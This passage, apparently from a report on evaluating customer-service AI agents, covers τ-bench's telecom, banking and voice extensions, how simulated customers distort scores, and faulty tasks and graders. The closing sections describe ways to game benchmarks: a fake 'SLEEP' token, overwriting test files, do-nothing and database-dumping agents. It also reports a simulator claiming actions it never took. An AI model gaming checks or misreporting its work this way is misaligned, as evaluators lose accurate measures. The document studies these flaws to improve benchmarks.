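The phone also makes the simulator's answers more accurate, because when the agent asks what the status bar shows, the simulator can look it up with a tool instead of inventing an answer. The tools return only text that a customer could read on the screen, and the simulator is supposed to act on the agent's requests, not plan its own repair. In 50 annotated telecom conversations, Barres and colleagues found simulator mistakes in 16 percent, far fewer than in retail. Mistakes that ruined the task occurred in 6 percent of telecom conversations and 12 percent of retail ones, but with 50 conversations per domain, that is three cases compared with six, too few to support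 a firm conclusion.

A program composes the telecom tasks from single faults. Three kinds of function define each fault:

- An initialisation function causes it, for example by turning off mobile data.
- A solution function is the tool call that repairs it. Here the customer switches mobile data back on.
- An assertion function checks the result. In this example, mobile data must be on and a speed test must report an excellent connection.

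Faults that exclude each other go into one group, and the program picks at most one fault from each group. If a family of tasks has m groups with n_1, n_2, …, n_m faults, there are

(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1) … (n_m + 1)

combinations, where the "+ 1" stands for picking nothing from a group. The program then discards unsuitable combinations, such as a mobile-data task without any mobile-data fault. From 15 groups, Barres and colleagues obtained 2,285 tasks. They selected 114 of these for the benchmark, each with between two and nine faults.

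The software can verify such tasks without a human reader. According to *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an unofficial guide to the benchmark's code, it starts a fresh simulated phone, confirms that the phone works, applies the faults, replays the expected repairs and runs the assertions. Barres and colleagues also check that the task stays unsolved until the last repair is complete. These checks serve the same purpose as Terminal-Bench's checks with a reference solution and an untouched machine.

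Neither the agent nor the customer can repair some faults. If a PIN has locked the SIM card, the agent should transfer the customer to a human. Since a transfer doesn't fix the phone, the grader also checks the agent's actions for the transfer. For these tasks, this check closes the gap that let Mia's agent make an unnecessary transfer without penalty. In the remaining telecom tasks, the agent passes if all assertions hold, so it may use a different repair from the expected one, as in Terminal-Bench.

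### Separating reasoning from guiding the customer

An agent that fails a telecom task may not have worked out what was wrong with the phone, or it may have known but failed to get the customer to fix it. To separate these problems, Barres and colleagues ran the same tasks in three modes:

- In Default mode, the agent works with the simulated customer as usual.
- In No-User mode, there is no customer. The agent receives a ticket that describes the problem and operates the phone itself.
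- In Oracle Plan mode, the agent receives the full list of correct tool calls but still has to get the customer to carry out their share.

An agent that succeeds in No-User mode but fails in Default mode can solve the problem, so it probably has trouble with the conversation. If it fails in Default mode but succeeds when given the plan, it can guide a customer but has trouble finding the solution.

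GPT-4.1 passed 34 percent of the tasks in Default mode, and o4-mini passed 42 percent. Their success rates were 18 and 25 percentage points higher, respectively, in No-User mode. The plan also helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. Guiding a customer was therefore only one of the obstacles these models faced. In tasks that required more than seven actions, success in Default mode was close to zero, and No-User mode gave a smaller advantage.

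The gap between the modes reflects more than communication skill. In No-User mode, the ticket includes the criteria for success, and the agent reads the phone directly instead of relying on the simulated user's description. Simulator mistakes also lower the Default score. A company could still use the comparison to decide what to work on. If an agent does badly in No-User mode, training it to explain steps more clearly won't help much.

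Barres and colleagues also varied the customer. In some tasks, the customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who knows the basics and patiently confirms each step. In others, the customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and gets flustered when asked to reboot the phone. The agents did better with the administrator. When the customer had no description, the agents did about as badly as with the librarian or worse, so omitting the description does not produce an average customer.

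### Banking and a library of documents

By early 2026, the best text models completed about 85 percent of the tasks across retail, airline and telecom. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models hosted by many providers, now uses the airline domain to check providers rather than rank models. Its best airline result on 20 November 2026 was 80.0 percent, from GPT-5.1 on OpenRouter.

In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added a banking domain and spoken conversations, and made corrections to the older tasks. In the older domains, the agent is given its whole policy. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) instead spreads the bank's rules across 698 documents, which total about 195,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It has 97 tasks, and the average task depends on 18.6 documents and needs 9.5 tool calls.

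The agent also has to discover most of its tools. It starts with 14 and can use another 51 once it finds their names in the documents. In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and wants to freeze a bank card. The agent finds that the rules for this card and its recent transactions don't allow a freeze, so it has to cancel the card instead.

Shi and colleagues generated the documents by first having language models create a structured list of products with their fees, interest rates and conditions. They then used other prompts to turn these facts into help articles and internal guidelines. The structured list helps the task author check that a question, such as which savings account meets three conditions, has only one answer. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one and worked through at least one correct solution by hand.

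The simulated customer follows conditional rules at important moments and improvises the rest. Under one rule, the customer finds a card in a jacket pocket, but only after the agent has frozen all three debit cards. Such rules make it possible to test how an agent handles a change of circumstances without scripting the whole conversation. Annotators read 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulator made a mistake that could ruin the task.

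Shi and colleagues tested agents with several kinds of search and, in a separate condition, gave them exactly the documents they needed. Supplying the documents serves the same purpose as the modes in τ²-bench, because it tests reasoning without search. The table shows success rates with command-line search, the best kind of search on average, and with the right documents supplied.

| Model | Agent searches | Documents supplied |
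|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% |

When agents had to search for the documents they needed instead of being given them, Gemini 3 Pro lost more than half of its successes and GPT-5.2 lost less than a quarter. Even with the right documents, every model failed most tasks. Some agents recommended a savings account with a heavily advertised bonus when another account paid more without that bonus. Others credited money to a customer who claimed that the bank had approved his disputes, although the system had just shown that a dispute was still under review. Without any documents, the average success rate was about 2 percent, so agents could not just guess the bank's rules.

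Scores have since doubled. A later update from Sierra reported a best result of about 37 percent. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5. A run has 97 tasks, each worth about one point, so these three are practically level. Artificial Analysis ran its own trials, and its set-up may differ from that of Shi and colleagues. Even so, the best agents now score higher when they search for documents themselves than any model did in March when given the right ones.

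### Spoken conversations

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into full-duplex phone calls, in which both sides can speak at the same time. The caller can interrupt, cough or talk to someone else in the room, and the agent has to deal with this while it looks up an order.

The software divides each call into 200-millisecond steps. In each step, the caller and the agent each send exactly 200 milliseconds of sound, which may be silence. The voice services measure time by the audio they receive rather than by the clock, so the software can pause the call while a language model works out what the caller does next. The simulator can therefore use a slow but capable model without creating awkward silences.

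The simulator writes the caller's words, and a speech program reads them aloud in one of seven voices. The software then adds background noise and the sound quality of a phone line. A language model decides at intervals whether the caller should interrupt or murmur "mm-hmm". The simulator receives a transcript of the agent's speech, not the audio, so it never mishears the agent.

As in the text version, the final database must match the target. Ray and colleagues changed the check for required information, because an agent that says "fifty-four dollars and four cents" may not produce the string "54.04". They use a language model to judge whether the caller received the information. Comparisons between voice and text are therefore close but not exact, although *τ-voice*, Sierra's post about the benchmark, describes the evaluator as identical to the one for text agents.

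Voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were tested under two conditions. "Clean" calls have American accents, no background noise and no interruptions. "Realistic" calls have varied accents, noise, brief dropouts and a caller who interrupts.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text, with reasoning (GPT-5) | 85% |
| Text, without reasoning (GPT-4.1) | 54% |
| Voice, clean calls | 31–51% |
| Voice, realistic calls | 26–38% |

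Even on clean calls, all three voice models did worse than a text model without reasoning. Many calls failed at the start, when the agent misheard a name or an email address and could not verify the caller's identity. Accents made xAI's model perform much worse but barely affected Google's, so an average over callers can hide poor service for some of them. A speech program generated the accents, so Sierra treats the exact numbers as indicative.

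Ray and colleagues also scored how the agents handled the conversation. OpenAI's model answered fastest, after 0.9 seconds on average, but it was the worst at ignoring sounds and remarks that were not meant for it. In one retail call, the caller said "give me a moment" to someone else, and Google's model broke off its question to tell the caller to take their time.

The best voice score rose from 30 percent for a model from August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026, when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it acts. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a new version, τ-Voice 2.0. According to its speech-to-speech leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-Live models are tested with a caller whose speech the software generates in real time, and they get extra instructions to leave reasoning and tool calls to a second model. All other models get the standard caller and only the shared instructions,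 so the scores don't all come from the same test.

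## How the simulated user changes the result

An agent's score on a customer-service benchmark depends partly on the simulated customer, which determines when the agent learns an order number, whether it hears about a second request, and when the conversation ends. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by changing the model that played the customer while keeping the agent (GPT-4o) and the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench the same. The agent succeeded in 67.0 percent of trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore gain about nine points on a rival by using a different simulator.

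A simulator can be good at following the benchmark's instructions or at behaving like a real customer, and it may do one without the other. In one airline task, the simulated customer is supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up. A simulator that gives up after the first refusal has not followed its instructions, even though plenty of real customers would also give up at that point.

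### Whether the simulator follows its instructions

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested how well simulated users followed their instructions on 375 tasks from the retail, airline, telecom and banking domains. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven other models each played the customer once per task.

Claude Opus 4.8 first turned each customer's private instruction, together with the benchmark's general rules for simulators, into a list of pass-or-fail criteria. There were 5.7 per task on average, and each had to quote the passage it came from. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the lists. Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them. If m criteria apply to trial i, the simulator's fidelity in that trial is

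f_i = c_i1 × c_i2 × … × c_im

where c_ij is 1 if the simulator met criterion j and 0 if it did not. The User Fidelity Score is the average of f_i over all trials. It is a strict measure, since a single broken instruction reduces a trial's fidelity to zero. A simulator that met each of six criteria 95 percent of the time, independently, would score only about 74 percent.

| Simulator | Agent's success rate | User Fidelity Score | Simulator cost per conversation |
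|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | 5.6 cents |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 18.4 cents |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | 2.5 cents |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | 1.8 cents |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | 1.5 cents |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | 1.4 cents |

The success rates and fidelity scores are averages over the four domains. With one trial per task, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not one of 15 points. In the airline domain alone, the same agent's success rate ranged from 64 to 92 percent.

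The agent's success rate doesn't show which simulators follow their instructions. The agent did almost equally well when Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B simulated the user, but Qwen broke an instruction in 39 percent of conversations and Sonnet in 22 percent. Price isn't a reliable guide either, since Sonnet cost ten times as much as Gemma-31B and followed its instructions less faithfully.

Across all simulators, the customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4 percent of the trials that the agent passed, so those successes came from conversations that differed from what the task prescribed.

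These figures depend on a judge model that also wrote the criteria, and only one of the two researchers checked a sample of its work. In the telecom domain, a program can check the simulator without a judge by comparing the customer's tool calls with those the task requires. Of 658 telecom conversations, 54 lacked a required action. The judge had passed the simulator on every criterion in 23 of those 54, so the fidelity score evidently misses some errors.

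### Why early disclosure barely changes the success rate

The simulators' most common failure was giving information too early. Under the benchmark's instructions, they should wait until the agent asks for a detail, but Qwen3.6-35B began one telecom conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002."

Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's success with and without each type of failure, keeping the simulator and domain the same. When the customer abandoned or changed the goal, the agent's success rate was 52 points lower on average. Early disclosure changed the success rate by only about 4 points on average, and the agent did slightly better with it in more than half of the comparisons.

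When a simulated customer volunteers information early, the task becomes a less valid test of gathering information, because the agent doesn't have to notice what is missing and ask for it. Among successful trials, agents made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average when the customer disclosed information early. These trials still count as full passes because the grade depends largely on the final state of the database or phone, which is the same whether the customer gives his number at once or three messages later.

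A simulator can also report events that didn't happen. In another telecom trial, Gemma-26B told the agent that it was switching off airplane mode but never called the tool. The agent passed even though the phone stayed in airplane mode.

Because simulators fail in different ways, their overall fidelity scores can mislead. Leaving out the criteria about early disclosure moves Qwen3.6-35B from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B from fourth to last. Qwen is probably a poor choice for testing whether agents ask the right questions, but it may be acceptable for testing whether they apply a refund policy correctly.

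### Comparing simulators with people

A simulator could follow its script perfectly and still be unrealistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in the 165 original τ-bench tasks, with three people for each task. They gave the same roles to 31 language models. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of trials with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, in up to 77.8 percent of trials.

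In one retail task, the user plays Daiki Johnson, a customer who wants to return an air purifier. The conversation took eight turns when a person played him and three when GPT-4o did. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, and later wasn't sure which order was the right one. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, mentioned without being asked that it had forgotten the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message.

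The same differences appeared across tasks. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0 percent of their messages, compared with 1.0 percent for GPT-4o. They used a polite expression in 15.3 percent of their messages, compared with 49.0 percent for GPT-4o. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while the models tended to politely suggest an alternative. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe the result as an "easy mode" for agents.

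They combine their comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

The first four terms cover communication style, the way customers provide information, their questions and expressions of uncertainty, and their reactions to problems. Each is an average over several measured features. If a feature has the value M for a simulator and H for people, their similarity is

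100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), Zhou, Sun and colleagues group the tasks by difficulty. For each group, they take the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. They then average these differences, giving more weight to groups with more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

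Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

A high index doesn't guarantee a realistic success rate, though. GPT-5.1 had one of the best indices, 73.5, but a calibration error of 0.172. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people. Someone who only wants to estimate the success rate would do better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though it sounds less like a person, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the components separately.

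The participants were also playing a role, which complicates the comparison. Seshadri and colleagues, who ran their own human study on τ-bench, examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed 62.2 percent of the failures with people and 40.0 percent of those with simulators to the customer alone. Some of these participants may have misread a task description, which a real customer wouldn't have. But real customers can be unclear in other ways, so the gap between 63.6 and 77.8 percent might overestimate or underestimate how much simulators overstate an agent's performance.

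Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and several others. Their participants all lived in the United States and talked to only one agent model. Known errors in the original τ-bench tasks may also affect the exact success rates, although people and simulators received the same tasks. In a smaller test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, five simulators ranked in roughly the same order on the index as before, but nobody repeated the human part of the study with that agent.

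### When the customer and the grader disagree

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They considered it successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the grader had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it had passed. The association between the two verdicts, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.168 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Participants also gave nearly the same ratings for efficiency, smoothness and overall quality whether the grader had passed or failed the conversation.

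Some disagreement is expected because the customer doesn't see the company's policy. Mia Li, for example, would be pleased if an agent broke the rules to cancel her ticket and annoyed if it correctly refused. Participants could choose a separate answer when the agent refused on policy grounds and explained why clearly, and the grader had passed 81 percent of the conversations where they chose it. Faulty tasks may explain some of the other disagreements. Neither verdict can replace the other, because a company needs its agent to follow the policy and also wants satisfied customers.

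Asking the simulated customer to rate the agent doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than the people who had talked to it did, by 55 percent of the rating scale for how human it seemed and by 18 percent for overall quality.

### Differences between groups of customers

Testing an agent with one simulated user produces a single success rate, even if the agent serves some people much worse than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each participant completed four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

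The agent succeeded in 45.2 percent of the trials with US participants. It succeeded in 50.6 percent of trials with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was 19 percentage points among participants aged 55 and over, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Because the groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study does not establish that wording caused the whole gap. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details when it served AAVE speakers, which likely contributed to the difference.

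The comparison between countries included only people aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded in 46.2 percent of trials with Indian participants, 43.7 percent with Nigerians and 43.5 percent with Kenyans. These differences were not statistically significant.

Simulated customers also predicted the results of some groups better than others. Among 18-to-34-year-olds, the average calibration error was 13.0 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

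Seshadri and colleagues' method probably exaggerates these errors. They assigned each task a difficulty level based on how often GPT-4o solved it in five trials with a simulated customer. On tasks it never solved in those trials, the agent succeeded in 30.8 percent of trials with US participants. But an agent can fail a task five times partly through bad luck, and it would then do better in new trials with any customer, including the same simulator. This affects every group, so it does not explain why the errors were larger for some groups than for others.

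### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

The easiest fix is a better prompt, but the results have been mixed. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use polite expressions sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. They also gave the simulated customer a name and home city from the relevant country, which reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

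Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found and tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent in messages from people on those tasks. But the share of messages with dashes, a habit of language models, rose from 59 to 73 percent, compared with under 2 percent for people. The simulator's overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

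Another approach is to have the simulator copy the habits of real people. For *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) extracted 7,275 profiles from people's conversations with a chatbot. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as leaving out the final full stop, along with examples from the person's messages. A judge model compared simulated conversations with the originals on five aspects of behaviour. The simulator matched the real user in 24.2 percent of these comparisons without a profile and in 45.3 percent with one.

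On τ-bench, the profiles lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 3.2 points in the airline domain and 3.5 in retail, averaged over six simulator models. The effect ranged from a loss of 15.5 points to a gain of 7.3, depending on the simulator and domain. Zhu, Tan and colleagues consider the profiles a realistic stress test. But without human customers for comparison, it is unclear whether the lower success rates are closer to what GPT-4.1 would achieve with real customers.

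Some of the new failures reveal weaknesses in the agent. A curt simulated customer asked it to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. It should have checked which ones the customer meant. The simulator caused other failures. In the task where the customer should insist on a refund five times without cancelling, a simulator with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel at the first opportunity. The profile made the customer's style more lifelike but also led the simulator to break its instructions.

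Zhu, Tan and colleagues also found that the stage directions in the original tasks made them harder for the agent. When told that the customer was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote sobs and choked-back tears between asterisks, while GPT-4o only said that it was upset. Removing such directions raised the agent's retail success rate with all six simulators, from an average of 61.4 to 68.4 percent. Some of the original difficulty therefore came from how each model acted out the customer's emotions.

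Researchers have also trained models to play users. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues trained User Language Models on real conversations and found that assistants appeared substantially less capable with these simulated users. But a poor simulator can also make an agent fail. In a study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, agents succeeded less often with each of four specialised user models than with people. The researchers blame this on the models' limited ability to follow complicated role descriptions. One of the models, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

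A stronger test is whether a trained simulator reacts sensibly to an agent unlike those it learned from. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a dataset of more than 4,000 conversations about clothes shopping. Participants talked to either a helpful assistant or one designed to misunderstand them, without knowing which. The researchers trained a simulator only on conversations with the helpful assistant, then tested it on the other. It expressed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, much as people had. A simulator given examples of human conversations but no extra training also adapted, while one given only general instructions stayed polite and patient. Even so, a program trained to tell people from simulators recognised nearly all the simulated conversations.

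### Whether rankings survive a change of simulator

An unrealistic simulator could still be useful for comparing agents. If it added ten percentage points to every agent's success rate, their ranking would still be correct.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of nine AI assistants with ratings from simulated conversations, using 909 human conversations about mathematics problems and writing tasks. Giving the simulated users profiles drawn from the human conversations raised the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the assistants in the same order. A simulated mathematics conversation cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one. The method needs some human data at first, but researchers can then reuse the profiles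 to test new assistants under the same conditions.

Two simulators can agree with each other more closely than either agrees with people. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models respond to people's emotions, ranked models using two simulators from different companies. After the researchers removed the models that served as their own simulated users, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, but their correlations with a ranking based on human preferences were 0.82 and 0.70. Two models that both simulators ranked in the middle came first and second with people, so comparing the simulators with each other would not have revealed this difference.

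Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested rankings in a different setting, where users and agents work together on products such as web apps, games and designs. They ranked nine agents by the reactions of real users, then repeated the ranking with six simulators. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of agents in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The best simulator reached 0.67, and one based on Sonnet 5 reached 0.44. Assuming no ties, the best simulator ordered 30 of the 36 pairs as real users did, and the Sonnet 5 simulator ordered 26. The same judge model classified the reactions of real and simulated users, which may have made the rankings look more alike than they were.

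One reason for the reversals is that a simulator may be too easily satisfied. In one example, a simulated user asked for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both image files, while another delivered only instructions for creating them with other software. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Such leniency raises the worse agent's score more than the better agent's, which hides the difference between them.

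Tests of how realistic simulated users are can miss problems that distort the ranking of agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to favour certain agents, and none of the four existing evaluation methods they tried detected the bias. Their own method detected it by comparing the agent rankings from simulated users with the ranking from real users.

A large difference between two agents is reasonable evidence that one is better if it appears with several simulators, but a difference of two or three points with a single simulator is not, even with enough trials to rule out chance.

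### Agents trained with simulated customers

Some developers also use simulated customers to train agents, so flaws that make a test easier can affect what an agent learns too. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. If a simulated customer always gives its phone number without being asked, an agent that never asks for it earns the same reward as one that does. Training then does little to teach the agent to ask, and it may struggle with real customers who wait for questions.

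Jain and Sandhu infer this risk from their finding that agents do less work when the customer discloses information early. They didn't train any agents, so the size of the effect is unknown. They suggest training agents with more and less faithful simulators and comparing the results.

The simulator's cost matters more in training, which requires so many conversations. Jain and Sandhu estimate that running 64 trials of each of 1,000 tasks would cost $1,100 with Gemma-31B as the simulator and $3,600 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They recommend the cheapest simulator that reaches the required fidelity.

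Small models trained to simulate users could reduce the cost further. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents MIMESIS-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. It scored 66.4 on Sotopia-Hard, a test of social interaction, compared with 54.2 for Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of the same size, and 70.4 for Claude Opus 5. But MIMESIS-9B came last among the six simulators that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested. It matched the overall behaviour of real users fairly well, but was the worst at preserving individual users' goals, requirements and manner, and at ranking agents. These results don't establish how well it works for training, and Meshi and Goldman say it is an open question how realistic a simulator must be for that use.

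### What to report about the simulator

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, is a useful example of disclosure. It names Claude Sonnet 5 as the simulated customer for its τ²-bench results and includes an appendix on how much the simulator alone changes them. It also states that its team reimplemented the harness, and it uses other developers' published scores only as points of reference.

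A report on any benchmark with a simulated customer should include:

- **The exact simulator.** This means the model version, its settings, the full prompt, and any profile or tools. Small details can matter. For example, Jain and Sandhu ran Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking because their software didn't pass on the setting.
- **Broken instructions.** Readers need to know how often the simulator broke its instructions, in what ways, and how many of the agent's successes were affected. Someone should check a sample of the judge model's decisions.
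- **Results with another simulator.** The second simulator should preferably come from a different company. The report should give both sets of scores and say whether the order of the agents changed.
- **A comparison with people, for any claim about real customers.** Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for the broad comparison and people for a smaller set of tasks, which should cover every domain and include easy and hard ones.

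For a human comparison, the report should also describe the participants and give separate results for different groups where there are enough people.

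## Faulty tasks and faulty grading

Even when the simulated customer behaves perfectly, an agent can fail a task it did correctly or pass one it did badly. The cause may be an unclear instruction, a broken environment, a wrong answer key or a poor grader. Some agents exploit these faults, but the faults also produce wrong grades for agents that honestly attempt the task.

### How correct work fails

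Ambiguous instructions are common in τ-bench. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail. One customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one. Such gaps lower the average score and make it vary more between trials.

Tests can also require something that the instruction never mentions, which lowers scores. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of datasets in the style of SWE-bench, describes tests that require one exact error message, so a model that fixes the bug but words the message differently fails. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found a similar fault in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The test for a task about speeding up a database query failed any agent that changed a single byte of the database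 file, although the instruction did not forbid such changes.

Impossible tasks also lower scores. If k of n tasks are impossible, the highest success rate any agent can reach is (n − k)/n. Some τ-bench airline tasks ask for actions on dates that have already passed, according to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page from Princeton's agent-evaluation project HAL. These differ from tasks that request something the policy forbids, which an agent can pass by refusing.

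A wrong answer key can raise or lower an agent's score. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the key included a $150 certificate, so an agent had to break the policy to pass. In a retail task, the key required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids. Such errors tend to lower the scores of careful agents and may raise those of careless ones.

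Finally, a sound task can break when something outside it changes. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its graders find elements of live web pages by their names in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. As a result, the agent they tested scored 28 percentage points too low.

### How bad work passes

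Weak tests inflate scores. KernelBench has agents write fast programs for graphics processors and checks the programs on random inputs. The inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout, so programs that would fail on other shapes passed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated scores by about 31 points.

CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, had a subtler fault in how it graded one kind of attack. In this attack, the agent sends a database a question with a command to pause if the answer is yes, and learns the answer from the delay. The grader only checked whether the pause command, `SLEEP`, appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even where the database never ran it. This inflated performance by 32.5 points.

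Changes in outside services can raise scores as well. One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task requires a document without overfull lines. After its environment stopped building properly, the tests had no correct version to compare against and passed results that the repaired tests reject.

### Errors of judge models

Some graders are language models, because a script cannot easily tell whether an answer has the right meaning. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses a judge model for some answers. The judge accepted empty replies on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". According to Zhu and colleagues, this error and loose text matching together raised WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. A judge can also wrongly reject a correct answer, for example because its format is unusual.

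The combined effect is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of trials in which the agent really succeeds, a the share of those successes that the grader fails, and b the share of real failures that it passes. The reported success rate is

q = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

If a judge wrongly passes 10 percent of failures and wrongly fails 10 percent of successes, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 82 percent, and one that succeeds 10 percent of the time scores 18 percent. A judge with equal error rates therefore raises the scores of weak agents and lowers those of strong ones.

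Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy, its consistency with itself and its agreement with people before using it. Agreement needs some care, because two judges agree on many items by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Buchanan and colleagues had several models judge which of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were faulty. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 69 tasks, or 78 percent. Since chance would produce about 50 percent agreement, kappa was 0.55. Two stronger systems, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, reached a kappa of 0.80 on the harder question of what kind of fault each task had, if any. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the judges were right, because both might make the same mistakes.

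### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues published a checklist in 2025 that turns their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into questions a benchmark builder can answer. To find out what goes wrong in practice, they gathered 78 benchmarks that eight AI companies had used for new models between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They studied 17 agent benchmarks from this collection and also drew on earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks.

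The first part of the checklist covers task validity, including whether the environment starts clean for every trial, whether the agent cannot access the answers, and whether an automatic reference solver exists. The second part covers outcome validity, and its criteria depend on the type of grader. A grader that compares database states, for example, should accept every state that a successful agent could produce. The third part covers reporting, including whether the builders publish the effect of known faults, measures of statistical uncertainty and the scores of trivial agents.

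The researchers applied the checklist to SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. When the researchers found a possible fault using the checklist, they tried to confirm it with an experiment. These experiments produced figures such as the 31 points for KernelBench.

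The checklist works better as a list of things to investigate than as a rating. Each item is worth one point, however much damage the flaw does, even though one failed item out of ten can make the other nine irrelevant. On the project's website, SWE-Lancer gets 80 percent for task validity, but an agent could overwrite the benchmark's test files and score 100 percent without solving any task.

### The do-nothing agent

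The checklist's best-known result comes from τ-bench. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns empty responses and never calls a tool. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed roughly 35 percent. An agent could pass only 6 percent of the retail tasks this way.

The tasks it passed are like the variant of Mia Li's request, where the database should stay unchanged. They belong in the benchmark because a good agent must be able to refuse. A second trick, dumping the whole database into the conversation, passes a few tasks graded only on whether certain text appears. With both tricks, an agent with no understanding could pass 40 percent of the airline tasks.

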